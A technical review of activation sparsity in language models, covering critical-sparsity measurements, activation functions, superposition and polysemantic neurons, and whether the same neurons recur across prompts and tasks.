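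They also compared two versions of Qwen3-4B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model and a "Thinking" model that writes out its reasoning before answering. As they dropped more neurons, the Thinking model held up slightly better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Moderate sparsity raised its score a little on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, the Thinking model's score fell faster than the ordinary model's, partly because sparsity made its reasoning longer and some answers exceeded the length limit set to save computing time. Dropping neurons can therefore reduce the computation per token but also make the model write more tokens.

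### Variation between tasks

A model can tolerate very different levels of sparsity on different tasks. Gemma models tended to tolerate more on tasks where they scored well, but Szatkowski and colleagues found no clear rule. They also tested LLaDA-8B, which has the architecture of Llama 3 8B but produces text by diffusion, refining a whole passage over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Its critical sparsity averaged 68% over ten tests. It was 51% on WinoGrande, where the model decides which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence, and 83% on PIQA.

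Two of the ten tests, HumanEval and MBPP, involve writing short Python programs. LLaDA's critical sparsity was 81% on HumanEval but 67% on MBPP, so the figure for a single test shouldn't be taken as a property of the model's coding ability. Some of the difference may be noise, because HumanEval has only 164 problems, and a model that solves fewer than 100 of them drops below 99% of its original score as soon as it loses one.

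Many methods for speeding up models set their thresholds on a small sample of text and then apply them to everything. Szatkowski and colleagues argue that such thresholds may not transfer to other tasks because of the variation in sparsity.

### Sparsity inside the experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router skips most of the feed-forward neurons for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses eight of the 128 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, or 6.25%. Szatkowski and colleagues applied their test within individual experts and found that the experts also tolerate the loss of many neurons. Average sparsity across experts was fairly stable from layer to layer, although some experts were far sparser than the others in their layer.

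The two kinds of sparsity multiply. If 60% of the neurons in each selected expert were dispensable, only 2.5% of the layer's expert neurons would be needed for a token.

Average sparsity also varied much less between tasks than it did in the dense models. Szatkowski and colleagues think differences between experts cancel out when there are so many of them. OLMoE-7B-A1B, a smaller model that uses eight of 64 experts, was less sparse, but its average varied just as little between tasks. Different tasks could still use different experts, or different neurons within the same experts, even when the average is stable.

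Dropping weak neurons from a dense model may work better than designing sparsity into the model. Luo and colleagues trained a dense model and several mixture-of-experts models, each with 0.1 billion parameters, on the same amount of data. With its weak neurons dropped, the dense model predicted text better than the mixture-of-experts models did with the same share of active neurons. These models are far too small to show whether the same is true for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

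### Models with ReLU-type layers

All the dense models above use smooth gates. Llama, Mistral and Qwen use Swish, and Gemma uses a similar curve called GELU. Nemotron-H-8B, an Nvidia model from 2025, uses plain feed-forward layers with a squared ReLU, which returns zero for every negative input and the square of every positive one. In October 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported that 92.73% of its activation values are exactly zero. They measured this over about a million tokens of web text, split into 256 passages of 4,096 tokens each. The least sparse passage averaged 91.76% zeros.

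Sparsity varied more between layers than between passages, ranging from 86.5% to 97.2% in the layers that Zhu and colleagues list. On average, about 1,560 of the 21,504 neurons in each feed-forward layer are active on a token, compared with the 4,300 that remain in Llama when 70% are masked.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the figures for Llama and Mistral allow some damage to the model, while Nemotron-H's figure counts only exact zeros, which can be removed without any. A test like critical sparsity would presumably give Nemotron-H an even higher figure, because some of its nonzero activations must also be negligible. Nemotron-H also differs from Llama in architecture, not just in activation function. Only four of its 52 blocks are attention layers, while 24 are feed-forward layers and 24 are Mamba blocks, which carry information along the text by a different method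 from attention.

*ReLU² Wins* made a fairer comparison using its own 1.3-billion-parameter models, which differed only in their activation function. The squared-ReLU model lost less than 0.1% of its performance at close to 90% sparsity, the best trade-off among the four functions tested. It performed about as well as the SwiGLU model when both used all their neurons.

### How sparsity changes with training data

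Luo and colleagues made a similar comparison over the course of training, in experiments that they first published in 2024. They trained gated models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, half with ReLU in the gate and half with Swish, which they call SiLU. At intervals they measured the sparsity that each model could bear for a 1% rise in perplexity. With more training data, the ReLU models became sparser and the SiLU models less sparse. Two curves fit the share of neurons that remain active:

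ReLU: active share = A₀ + exp(b − cDᵅ)

SiLU: active share = A₀ − c/Dᵅ

D is the number of training tokens in billions, and b, c, α and A₀ are constants fitted to each model, with c and α positive. As D grows, the second term shrinks towards zero in both formulas, leaving A₀ as the limit. The ReLU models approach their limit from above and the SiLU models from below. The published constants for the 1.2-billion-parameter models give these sparsities:

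| Training tokens | ReLU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 90.2% | 67.6% |
| 100 billion | 90.8% | 62.4% |
| Limit | 92.2% | 61.8% |

Across all five sizes, the limits are 92 to 94% for ReLU and 59 to 62% for SiLU. The SiLU limit is close to the 62% critical sparsity of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. The match may be partly luck, since the models and tests were very different, but it suggests that 60% sparsity is a reasonable rough figure for a SwiGLU model if only slight damage is acceptable.

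ReLU's extra sparsity reduced quality only slightly. At 1.2 billion parameters, the ReLU model averaged 60.0 on commonsense tests and 53.2 on reading comprehension, compared with 59.6 and 54.8 for the SiLU model. Luo and colleagues then trained a larger ReLU model, with 2.4 billion parameters, on nearly 800 billion tokens. They report its sparsity as 93.52%, which is the limit of the fitted curve rather than a direct measurement, but by 800 billion tokens the curve is within a tenth of a percentage point of that limit.

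Later work partly supports these trends. Zhu and colleagues found that the share of zeros in a small squared-ReLU model, with 162 million parameters, rose from about 50% at the start of training to 82%. The effect of model size is less settled. Luo and colleagues found almost no effect. Between their smallest and largest models, the limiting share of active neurons fell by 2.7 percentage points with SiLU and rose by 1.7 with ReLU. Szatkowski and colleagues found that sparsity increased with size by more than 20 percentage points within Gemma 3.

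The two studies hardly overlap in scale, which may explain much of the disagreement. Luo and colleagues also kept their models' proportions and training data nearly the same at every size, while the released Gemma models differ in shape and perhaps in training. Shape alone can affect sparsity. In ReLU models with 0.1 billion parameters, the active share rose with the ratio of width (the length of the hidden state) to depth (the number of layers) until the ratio reached about 114, then levelled off at around 8%. Narrower, deeper models were sparser, but the most extreme ones trained badly.

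### How much computation this could save

Feed-forward neurons hold about 70% of Llama-3-8B's parameters. A system that correctly predicted which 70% of these neurons to skip on each token could therefore leave out about half of the model's parameters. At 62% sparsity, it could leave out about 43%.

Real systems save less, because they have to predict the weak neurons or compute part of the layer to find them. Szatkowski and colleagues estimate that current models can run at 1.3 to 1.5 times normal speed in practice. They note that speculative decoding, in which a faster process drafts several tokens for the full model to check, can run at up to four times normal speed with no loss of quality.

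ReLU models can gain more speed from skipping inactive neurons. Luo and colleagues ran their 2.4-billion-parameter model at 41.8 tokens per second with PowerInfer, which skips these neurons, and at 10.2 with llama.cpp, which computes all neurons. Other differences between the two programs may account for part of this fourfold gain.

The saving is also largest when the computer handles one token at a time. When it processes many tokens together, it has to load every neuron that any of them activates. Zhu and colleagues point out that methods that skip the weights of inactive neurons don't work well in training, because different tokens activate different neurons.

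These percentages don't identify which neurons a token needs. The masking curves would look the same whether coding and translation left the same 70% of neurons idle or a different 70%. The percentages do limit how separate capabilities can be. If each token uses 20% of a layer, at most five tokens can have active sets with no neurons in common. Xiao and colleagues tested seven capabilities, so if we take one token from each, at least two of those tokens must share active neurons in each layer.

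## Does sparse activation show that neurons are specialised?

Sparse activation does not by itself show that a neuron is specialised. A neuron that is active on only 2% of tokens may still respond to several unrelated things, and training can make activations sparse even when the data contain nothing to specialise in. There is some evidence that sparser neurons are easier to describe, but it is weaker than it first looked.

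### Sparsity with nothing to learn

Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, studied two Transformers with plain ReLU layers, the language model T5-Base and the image classifier ViT-B16. Before training, random weights make about half of the neurons active on any input. After training, 3.0% were active in T5-Base and 6.3% in ViT-B16.

Li and colleagues tracked every neuron in the first layer of a trained T5 over 409,600 tokens. Each one was active at least occasionally, so dead neurons did not cause the sparsity. A few were active about half the time, but 93.5% were active on fewer than a tenth of the tokens. Different tokens therefore activate different neurons, as one would expect if the neurons were specialised.

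To find out whether meaningful data were responsible, Li and colleagues retrained the image model on data from which they had removed the meaning.

| Training data | What there was to learn | Active neurons after training |
|---|---|---|
| Real images, correct labels | Visual categories | 6.3% on average |
| Real images, random labels | Which label went with which image | Under 10% in every layer |
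| Random pixels in place of images | Which label went with which pattern | Under 10% in every layer |
| Random pixels, random labels, no example repeated | Nothing | About 10 to 20% in the middle layers |

In the second and third rows, neurons might have specialised in particular images, because a network can memorise a fixed set of random examples. That was not possible in the last row, where no example appeared twice and the labels had no connection with the pixels. Activity in the middle layers still fell far below the initial 50%, and the first four layers became even sparser than they did with real images.

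Sparsity is therefore weak evidence of specialisation, since it also appears where specialisation would be useless. However, the middle layers were considerably denser in the last experiment than in ordinary training, and Li and colleagues conclude that labels, images and the ability to fit the data all affect sparsity but do not fully explain it. They tested only images, so the results might differ for a language model trained on random text.

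### Why training pushes activations down

Li and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in the first steps of training. Take a network that ends in a ReLU layer, and write pᵢ for the input to neuron i, σ for ReLU and vᵢ for the neuron's output weights. The output is

f = σ(p₁)v₁ + σ(p₂)v₂ + … + σ(pₙ)vₙ

Suppose that training minimises the squared error ½‖f − y‖², where y is the target. For an active neuron, σ(pᵢ) is simply pᵢ, and the loss changes with pᵢ at the rate

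(f − y)·vᵢ = pᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + (the sum of σ(pⱼ) vⱼ·vᵢ over the other neurons) − y·vᵢ

Before training, the output weights are random. They average zero, are uncorrelated between neurons, and are unrelated to the target. The second and third terms therefore average zero, which leaves pᵢ times the average of ‖vᵢ‖². This is always positive, so raising pᵢ tends to raise the loss, and training lowers pᵢ.

For example, suppose a single neuron has an activation of 2, its target output is 3, and its output weight is equally likely to be +1 or −1. If the weight is +1, the output is 2 and the rate is −1, so training strengthens the neuron. If the weight is −1, the output is −2 and the rate is +5, so training weakens it much more. The average rate is +2, so training weakens the neuron on average. This happens because a random contribution is as likely to point away from the target as towards it, and its size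 adds to the error either way.

Language models minimise cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the correct token, but the result is similar. An active neuron with random output weights makes the model more confident in an arbitrary set of tokens, which raises the loss on average. Once the neuron's pre-activation pᵢ falls below zero on some token, ReLU outputs zero and no gradient passes through the neuron, so the loss on that token does not push pᵢ back up.

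The proof covers only the start of training, because the output weights soon depend on the targets. Li and colleagues point out that the share of active neurons in T5 fell early in training and then stayed low. In BERT, another early language model, the average input to the neurons started at zero and quickly became negative. Both observations fit the explanation but don't show that the initial push keeps activations sparse hundreds of thousands of steps later.

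This argument is harder to apply to Llama and Mistral, which use SwiGLU. In *First Activations Matter*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2024) repeat the cross-entropy argument for SwiGLU and claim that the downward push is weaker than with ReLU. Their derivation is loose, and it treats SwiGLU as a function of one input, although a gated neuron multiplies two projections. The squared-error version is easy to adapt. The average rate of change of the loss with the activation value aᵢ is aᵢ times the average of ‖vᵢ‖², which has the same sign as aᵢ, so the push is towards zero from both sides. The push weakens as aᵢ approaches zero, so one would expect many small values and few exact zeros, which is what researchers find in Llama. But Luo and colleagues found that models with a Swish gate became less sparse as training went on, which a push at the start of training can't explain.

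Later explanations look at where training ends up. They assume that the noise in training favours flat minima, which are settings of the weights where small changes barely raise the loss. For a network that ends in a ReLU layer and minimises squared error, the total curvature of the loss on one token, with respect to that layer's weights, is

K × Σ σ(pᵢ)² + ‖x‖² × Σ ‖vᵢ‖² over the active neurons

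where K is the length of the output and x is the layer's input. The first term comes from the output weights and grows with the activations. The second comes from the input weights, and an inactive neuron adds nothing to it. If two settings fit the data equally well, the one with fewer active neurons will therefore tend to be flatter. The argument extends beyond the first steps of training, but its premise is disputed, since researchers disagree about how strongly training favours flat minima.

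Sparsity may also have benefits unrelated to specialisation. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier in which only the 128 largest activations in each layer could be nonzero. When 80% of the training labels were wrong, it scored 30.8% on clean test images, compared with 25.4% for the ordinary version.

These explanations could be true whether or not neurons are specialised. Finding out whether a neuron has a single function requires looking at the inputs that activate it.

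### Why rare features share neurons

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as "this text is in Korean". If every feature had its own neuron, a model could represent no more features than it has neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can exceed this limit by representing each feature as a direction in the space of activations, with directions that overlap. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, in which the presence of one feature can look like the weak presence of another.

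They tested this with artificial features. Each feature xᵢ is absent (zero) with a fixed probability, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list x into a shorter vector h and tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training adjusts W and b to minimise the squared differences between x and x′, weighted by the importance of each feature.

The smallest interesting case has two equally important features and a single number h to store them in. One option is to dedicate h to the first feature, so that h = x₁, and to guess the average value of the second. The other option is to share:

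h = x₁ − x₂, x₁′ = ReLU(h), x₂′ = ReLU(−h)

If x = (0.8, 0), then h = 0.8 and the network rebuilds (0.8, 0) exactly. If x = (0, 0.6), then h = −0.6 and it rebuilds (0, 0.6) exactly. Sharing fails only when both features are present. If x = (0.8, 0.6), then h = 0.2 and the network outputs (0.2, 0), with a squared error of 0.72.

If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, the average error is p/3 − p²/4 with a dedicated neuron and p²/3 with a shared one. Sharing gives a lower average error when p is below 4/7, or about 57%.

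| Chance that each feature is present | Error if dedicated | Error if shared | Inputs on which the shared neuron is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 | 2% |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.0033 | 19% |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.083 | 75% |
| 90% | 0.098 | 0.27 | 99% |

Ignoring a rare feature causes error in proportion to how often it occurs, while making two rare features share a neuron causes error in proportion to how often they occur together. If each feature becomes ten times rarer, the first error falls about tenfold and the second about a hundredfold.

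Sparsity can therefore lead neurons to be shared rather than specialised. In the top row, the shared neuron is inactive on 98% of inputs, and it responds to two features because both are rare. Counting active neurons can't show whether a neuron that is active on 2% of tokens responds to one feature that occurs on 2% of them or to twenty unrelated features that each occur on 0.1%.

Elhage and colleagues observed the same change in larger toy networks, including one with 20 features of decreasing importance and five dimensions. When features were always present, the network stored only the five most important ones. As features became rarer, it stored more of them, at first in pairs of opposite directions like the pair above. A version without the final ReLU never stored more than five, because it couldn't filter out the interference.

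The number h in the example can be negative, and so can the activation value of a neuron in Llama. A ReLU neuron's activation cannot be negative, but features can still overlap in a ReLU layer if each one is spread over a different combination of neurons. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from such small models with artificial data.

The evidence from trained language models is mixed. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used probes, simple classifiers that detect a feature from a model's activations, and limited how many neurons each probe could read. It reports that early layers represent many features in superposition, using combinations of neurons, while middle layers contain neurons that seem to be dedicated to single features. So specialised neurons probably exist, but how common they are seems to depend on the layer.

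### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) tried to get rid of mixed neurons by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which makes superposition impossible. They report in *Towards Monosemanticity* that individual neurons were still polysemantic, and they gave up the approach. This suggests that overlap between features is not the only reason for mixed neurons.

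They explain this with a model that has a single neuron, which either fires or doesn't. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature is followed by its own token. The model is trained with cross-entropy.

If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly. On the other three features it can only divide its probability equally between three tokens, which gives a loss of ln 3. The average loss is

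¼ × 0 + ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has two tokens left to choose from, and its loss is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The polysemantic neuron never identifies any feature with certainty, but it gives the lower loss because it divides the possibilities more evenly and so passes more information to the rest of the model.

The same reasoning applies to a layer of neurons that fire much less than half the time. Suppose there are 100 equally common features and ten neurons, exactly one of which fires on each input. If each neuron responds to ten features, the loss is ln 10, or about 2.3. If nine of the neurons respond to one feature each and the tenth responds to the remaining 91, the loss is 0.91 × ln 91, or about 4.1. In the arrangement with the lower loss, every neuron is inactive on 90% of inputs but responds to ten different features.

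The result depends on how common the features are and on the loss used in training. If A made up 70% of inputs in the original example and the others 10% each, a neuron for A alone would give a loss of about 0.33, compared with 0.44 for a neuron that fired on A and B. A very common feature may therefore get its own neuron while rare ones share. Bricken and colleagues note that under squared error, which language models don't train with, the two kinds of neuron may do equally well, and in some cases training favours the dedicated kind.

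The example doesn't show that any given Llama neuron is polysemantic, because real neurons aren't limited to on and off, and Llama has thousands of active neurons per layer that can jointly identify a feature. It does rule out the general claim that enough sparsity would produce neurons with one meaning each. Bricken and colleagues also report that one of the 512 ReLU neurons in a real one-layer language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

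### A model built for sparser activations

Sparser activation may still make neurons easier to describe, even if it doesn't guarantee one meaning each. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tested this by changing the activation function. Their replacement, SoLU, multiplies each entry of a layer's input vector by its share under softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1 and gives most of the total to the largest:

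SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Large values therefore suppress small ones. SoLU turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0) and leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged, but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size. It largely preserves a feature that has its own neuron but weakens one spread over many neurons.

Elhage and colleagues trained SoLU models and ordinary ones in five sizes, from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters). Members of the team evaluated 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, an evaluator looked at text on which it fired strongly and had a minute or two to find a single rule or category that explained at least 80% of the strongest firings.

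In the four smaller sizes, the share of neurons with a plausible description rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest, it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that large models may have more sophisticated neurons that take longer to understand, or that something about deep models weakens the effect.

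"Softmax Linear Units" reports the greatest improvement in interpretability in early layers, where the researchers had made almost no progress with ordinary models. They found neurons for words that the model splits into several tokens, and separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. A neuron in a middle layer responded to numbers only when they counted people. Neurons in late layers helped to spell out words. For example, one fired on "st" and raised the probability of "rag", as part of spelling "stragglers". These functions are much narrower than "coding" or "translation", so even a perfectly readable neuron would be only a small part of a capability.

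With SoLU alone, the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding LayerNorm, which rescales a vector to a standard size, after the activation function. But LayerNorm also restores features that SoLU has shrunk. When no neuron is strongly active, it scales a pattern of many small values back up to normal size, so the pattern can affect the output.

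To test whether the model used this route, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in the names of body parts. After LayerNorm, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The researcher knew which examples were which, so the result is only suggestive. If it holds more widely, SoLU made some features readable but moved others into small values, where they were harder to find than before. Looking only at a model's strongest activations could then miss those features. Weak activations may matter less in Llama, which has no LayerNorm between a neuron's activation value and its output weights.

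Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure. A neuron may have one clear theme when it fires strongly and many unrelated ones when it fires weakly, especially if the model's design encourages clear themes in strong firings. The 60% is therefore the share of neurons with a recognisable theme when they fire strongly, and the share with a single meaning over their whole range could be much lower. The experiment also compared activation functions, so it doesn't show that the sparser neurons within an ordinary Llama model are more readable. The extra LayerNorm alone produced about half the improvement in the 16-layer model.

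Neurons may still help explain behaviour even if they have more than one meaning. Arora and colleagues found that about a hundred neurons control subject-verb agreement, and this finding doesn't require any of those neurons to have only one meaning.

### Entangled neurons in Llama

Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, looked for highly polysemantic neurons in Llama-3-8B and two other models. They use two terms differently from work on activation sparsity. They call one row of any feed-forward weight matrix a "neuron", so the gate weights and input weights of one Llama neuron count as two. By "sparsity" they mean weight sparsity.

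For most rows, the outputs over many tokens form a bell curve, but for a small group they don't. Sawmya and colleagues measure how much a row's outputs differ from a bell curve using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the outputs would have to move to form one. They first rescale the outputs to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that only the shape of the distribution matters. In Llama-2-7B, a randomly chosen row scored 0.050 and one of the unusual rows scored 0.524.

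They call the high scorers Wasserstein neurons and describe them as highly entangled. The reasoning starts from superposition. When many features overlap, some neurons have to separate inputs that look alike. Sawmya and colleagues therefore compare inputs in pairs:

mapping difficulty = average of (difference between outputs / difference between inputs)

with both differences rescaled so that neurons are comparable. A row with a high score gives very different outputs for similar inputs. In Pythia-1.4B, a smaller language model, this score rose closely with the Wasserstein distance.

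Wasserstein neurons matter a great deal to performance. Sawmya and colleagues took the 3% of rows with the highest distances in Llama-3-8B and removed many of their weights. This harmed the model far more than removing weights from random rows, and more than removing them from the rows with the largest average outputs, the most variable outputs or the largest weights. Performance collapsed when they removed at least 95% of the weights in the high-distance rows, but the model kept most of its abilities when they did the same to random rows.

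Sawmya and colleagues then divided the inputs to each layer into 16 clusters and pruned a separate copy of these rows for each cluster. This recovered much of the lost performance for Wasserstein neurons but little for random ones. Within clusters, the outputs of 98% of Wasserstein neurons were closer to a bell curve, and the median fall in their distance from it was 42%. They take this as strong evidence that the clusters separate the different roles of an entangled neuron.

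The evidence that these neurons have several meanings is weaker than the evidence that they matter. A neuron with a single function can also have outputs far from a bell curve. A row that gives one value on the 10% of tokens containing a certain feature and another value on the rest has a Wasserstein distance of about 0.76, higher than that of the "entangled" row in Llama-2-7B. By contrast, a sum of many small, independent influences tends towards a bell curve. A detector for one subtle distinction would also have a high mapping difficulty, because it separates similar inputs. Clustering would make its outputs look more regular too, if the feature were mostly present in some clusters and absent in others. The measure may therefore pick out specialised neurons as well as polysemantic ones.

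The pruning result is more directly relevant to capabilities. Removing weights from the same 3% of rows hurt both mathematics and general reasoning much more than pruning random rows did. The two abilities may share neurons, or the 3% may include some rows that matter mainly for mathematics and others that matter mainly for general reasoning. Sawmya and colleagues pruned all of these rows together, so their result is consistent with either possibility.

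## Do the same neurons stay active across a prompt or a task?

Activation sparsity means that few neurons are active on any one token. If a model has a group of neurons dedicated to coding, largely the same neurons should also stay active across tokens and across coding prompts. Active neurons do seem to recur within a prompt, and to some extent within a task. But many of the recurring neurons are active in every task, so recurrence alone doesn't identify a group dedicated to one capability.

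### How quickly independent sets would cover a layer

Suppose that each token activates a share a of a layer's neurons, independently of every other token. A neuron stays inactive on one token with probability 1 − a, and on T tokens in a row with probability (1 − a)ᵀ. The share of neurons that are active at least once is therefore

share used after T tokens = 1 − (1 − a)ᵀ

| Tokens | 7% active per token | 20% active per token | 30% active per token |
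|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 20% | 30% |
| 5 | 30% | 67% | 83% |
| 10 | 52% | 89% | 97% |
| 20 | 77% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |

If each token activated a random 20% of a layer's neurons, independently of the other tokens, ten tokens would together activate 89% of the layer. At about 7% per token, as in Nemotron-H, a short sentence would still activate three-quarters of each layer. If every token activated the same 20%, the share would stay at 20% however long the text.

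Real models presumably fall somewhere in between, and the overlap between pairs of tokens doesn't show where. In a hypothetical layer of 1,000 neurons, each token activates the same 100 neurons plus another 100 drawn at random from the remaining 900. Any two tokens then have a high overlap, sharing about 111 of their 200 active neurons (56%), but after twenty tokens about 915 of the 1,000 neurons have been active at least once.

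Counting how often each neuron is active is more informative. If each neuron had an independent 20% chance of being active on each token, almost every neuron would be active on between 8 and 32 tokens out of 100. A neuron active on 80 would clearly be recurring by more than chance. Li and colleagues counted this way for T5, but they used a general body of text, so their count can't show whether the recurring neurons were specific to any task.

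### Repetition within a prompt

GRIFFIN, a method Dong, Chen and Chi published in 2024, relies on neurons staying active through a sequence, a pattern known as flocking. Ma and colleagues describe it as keeping a fixed number of neurons in each layer for the whole generation phase. It needs no extra training and halves the computation in that phase.

Ma and colleagues compared GRIFFIN with their own method, threshold-based dynamic activation (TDA). TDA runs the whole network on the prompt, marks the neurons that exceed a threshold in each layer, and uses only those neurons for every token of the answer. The number of neurons can therefore differ between layers. In the tests below, both methods left out half of the feed-forward neurons. XSum tests summarization, while CoQA and QASPER test question answering about a text. Higher scores are better.

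| Model and test | All neurons | GRIFFIN | TDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, XSum | 29.6 | 27.1 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, CoQA | 82.9 | 82.4 | 82.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, QASPER | 28.9 | 27.4 | 28.4 |
| Mistral-7B, XSum | 28.7 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| Mistral-7B, CoQA | 80.7 | 78.2 | 80.6 |
| Mistral-7B, QASPER | 24.6 | 22.1 | 24.1 |

If these results are right, half the neurons, chosen once, are nearly enough for a whole answer. But GRIFFIN's figures need confirmation. On all nine tests that Ma and colleagues ran, its scores for these two models differ from the full model's by exact multiples of half a point, which is very unlikely in real measurements. The results also include no comparison with half the neurons chosen at random, or chosen from a prompt for another task, so we can't tell how much it matters that the neurons were chosen using the prompt itself.

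Ma and colleagues also looked at what makes the same neurons recur across tokens. They recorded which neurons were active for the first 16 tokens of a news article, first with each token on its own and then with the tokens in sequence. The tokens had more active neurons in common when they were in sequence, and this effect was stronger for lists of random words. Random words have no shared topic or task, so neurons can recur for reasons unrelated to any capability.

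In a second test, they compared 13 short phrases, most of them versions of "Almost one million people visited the city". Some began with the heading "### Article:". Removing the heading changed which neurons were active more than keeping it and replacing "Almost" with "Less than". They conclude that earlier tokens influence which neurons are active far more than the meaning of the current token does. They acknowledge that the samples were tiny, and they judged much of the evidence by eye. Still, differences in active neurons between coding and translation prompts may partly reflect layout and opening words, which usually differ along with the ability required.

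The diffusion model LLaDA-8B allows a different test of repetition, because it revises a whole passage many times. Szatkowski and colleagues recorded its active neurons at each step while it solved HumanEval programming problems. They compared the sets A and B from two steps by Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two identical sets score 1. Two random sets that each contain 20% of a layer's neurons score about 0.11, since they share 4% of the layer and together cover 36%.

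While the model worked on a single coding problem, sparsity stayed near 80%, but the set of active neurons changed. Similarity between consecutive steps was fairly constant, while similarity to the first step's set fell quickly. Szatkowski and colleagues judged the overlap too low for one step to reuse the previous step's neurons, except perhaps in the earliest layers.

This is consistent with the results for GRIFFIN, because a set containing half the layer can include most of the neurons each token needs even if the strongest 20% keep changing. The input to a diffusion model also changes a lot between steps, as words replace blanks. Szatkowski and colleagues note that earlier work on ordinary left-to-right models found that active sets were relatively stable after the prompt.

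### Overlap within and between tasks

Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026), in *SelectInfer*, looked for neurons that recur across many prompts. Their aim was to fit language models onto small devices by loading only some of the neurons. They distinguish task-specific neurons, which are active throughout one kind of task, from model-specific neurons, which are active in every kind. To rank the neurons in a layer, they add up each one's absolute activation values over all the tokens processed:

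score of neuron n = Σ |aₙ(t)| over all tokens t

A high sum doesn't show that a neuron stays active from token to token. A neuron with an activation of 10 on one token and 0 on nine others gets the same sum as one with an activation of 1 on all ten.

They ran Llama-3.2-3B on questions about the everyday physical world (PIQA), news summarization (CNN/DailyMail) and German-to-English translation (WMT16), and kept the top 40% of neurons in each layer. The table compares their results with what random lists of neurons of the same size would give.

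| Comparison of top-40% lists | Reported overlap | Random lists, as a share of each list | Random lists, as Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of ten prompts from the same task | 59 to 70% | 40% | 25% |
| Two tasks, in the test for model-specific neurons | 68 to 72% | 40% | 25% |
| All three tasks together | about 60% | 16% | 8% |
| Two tasks, in the test for task-specific neurons | 24 to 26% | 40% | 25% |

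The second and fourth rows report very different results for what appears to be the same measurement. Kabakibo and colleagues describe both as the overlap between the top 40% of neurons for different tasks. They take the high figure as proof of a shared core and the low one as proof that each task activates its own neurons. Calculating overlap differently can't fully explain the gap, because lists that share 70% of their members still have a Jaccard similarity of 54%.

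The low figure is also weak evidence of specialisation. Random lists would give the same figure if it is a Jaccard similarity. If it is instead the shared fraction of each list, it is well below chance, which would mean that neurons active in one task tend to be inactive in another. That would be hard to reconcile with the shared core.

Taken at face value, the high figures suggest that few neurons are task-specific. If any two lists share 70% of their members and all three share 60%, then 80% of each list also appears on at least one of the others, and 20% is unique to its task. With random lists, 36% would be unique. Lists for different tasks also overlap about as much as lists from the same task, although the within-task comparison used only ten prompts at a time and so was noisier.

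### Choosing neurons for a task and testing them

A more practical test is whether neurons chosen on some examples of a task work well enough on other examples of it. Kabakibo and colleagues loaded 70% of the neurons in most layers: 30% chosen for the task and 40% chosen across tasks. For each prompt, they computed only 40% of the layer's neurons, which were the task's 30% and another 10% chosen based on the prompt. They chose the translation neurons using German, French and English text, so Romanian was a new language in the test.

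The scores below are BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. CoreInfer is an earlier method that chooses the neurons from the current prompt alone.

| Model and translation | All of the loaded 70% | 40%, mostly chosen for the task | 40%, chosen by CoreInfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, German to English | 34.9 | 25.7 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Romanian to English | 33.4 | 26.0 | 5.0 |
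| Qwen2.5-3B, German to English | 28.0 | 8.3 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Romanian to English | 20.3 | 4.8 | 4.1 |

In Llama-3.2-3B, the chosen neurons worked as well for Romanian as for German, so they weren't useful only for the languages used to select them. But both tests had English output, so the neurons may just be good for writing English. The experiments didn't include translation with the neurons chosen for summarisation, which would have shown whether the choice of task mattered. In Qwen2.5-3B, the same procedure lost most of the translation quality in both languages.

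CoreInfer's poor results also show that the neurons a prompt activates can be a poor predictor of those needed to answer it. One possible reason is that a German prompt activates neurons for reading German, while answering in English requires neurons for writing English. However, CoreInfer did better than the task-based selection in Qwen2.5-3B on SQuADv2, a set of questions about short passages, getting 32.6% of answers exactly right compared with 24.3%.

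Liang, Wang and colleagues, in *SEAP*, a paper for the AAAI conference of 2026, went further and made a separate pruned version of the network for each kind of task. They sorted tasks into five categories: code, mathematics, commonsense, reading and knowledge. For each category they ran sample prompts through LLaMA2-7B and scored every neuron. In one version, the score is

importance = variance of the activation × squared length of the weight vector

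They then removed the lowest-scoring neurons, along with whole attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer). A small classifier reads the start of each input and picks the version to use.

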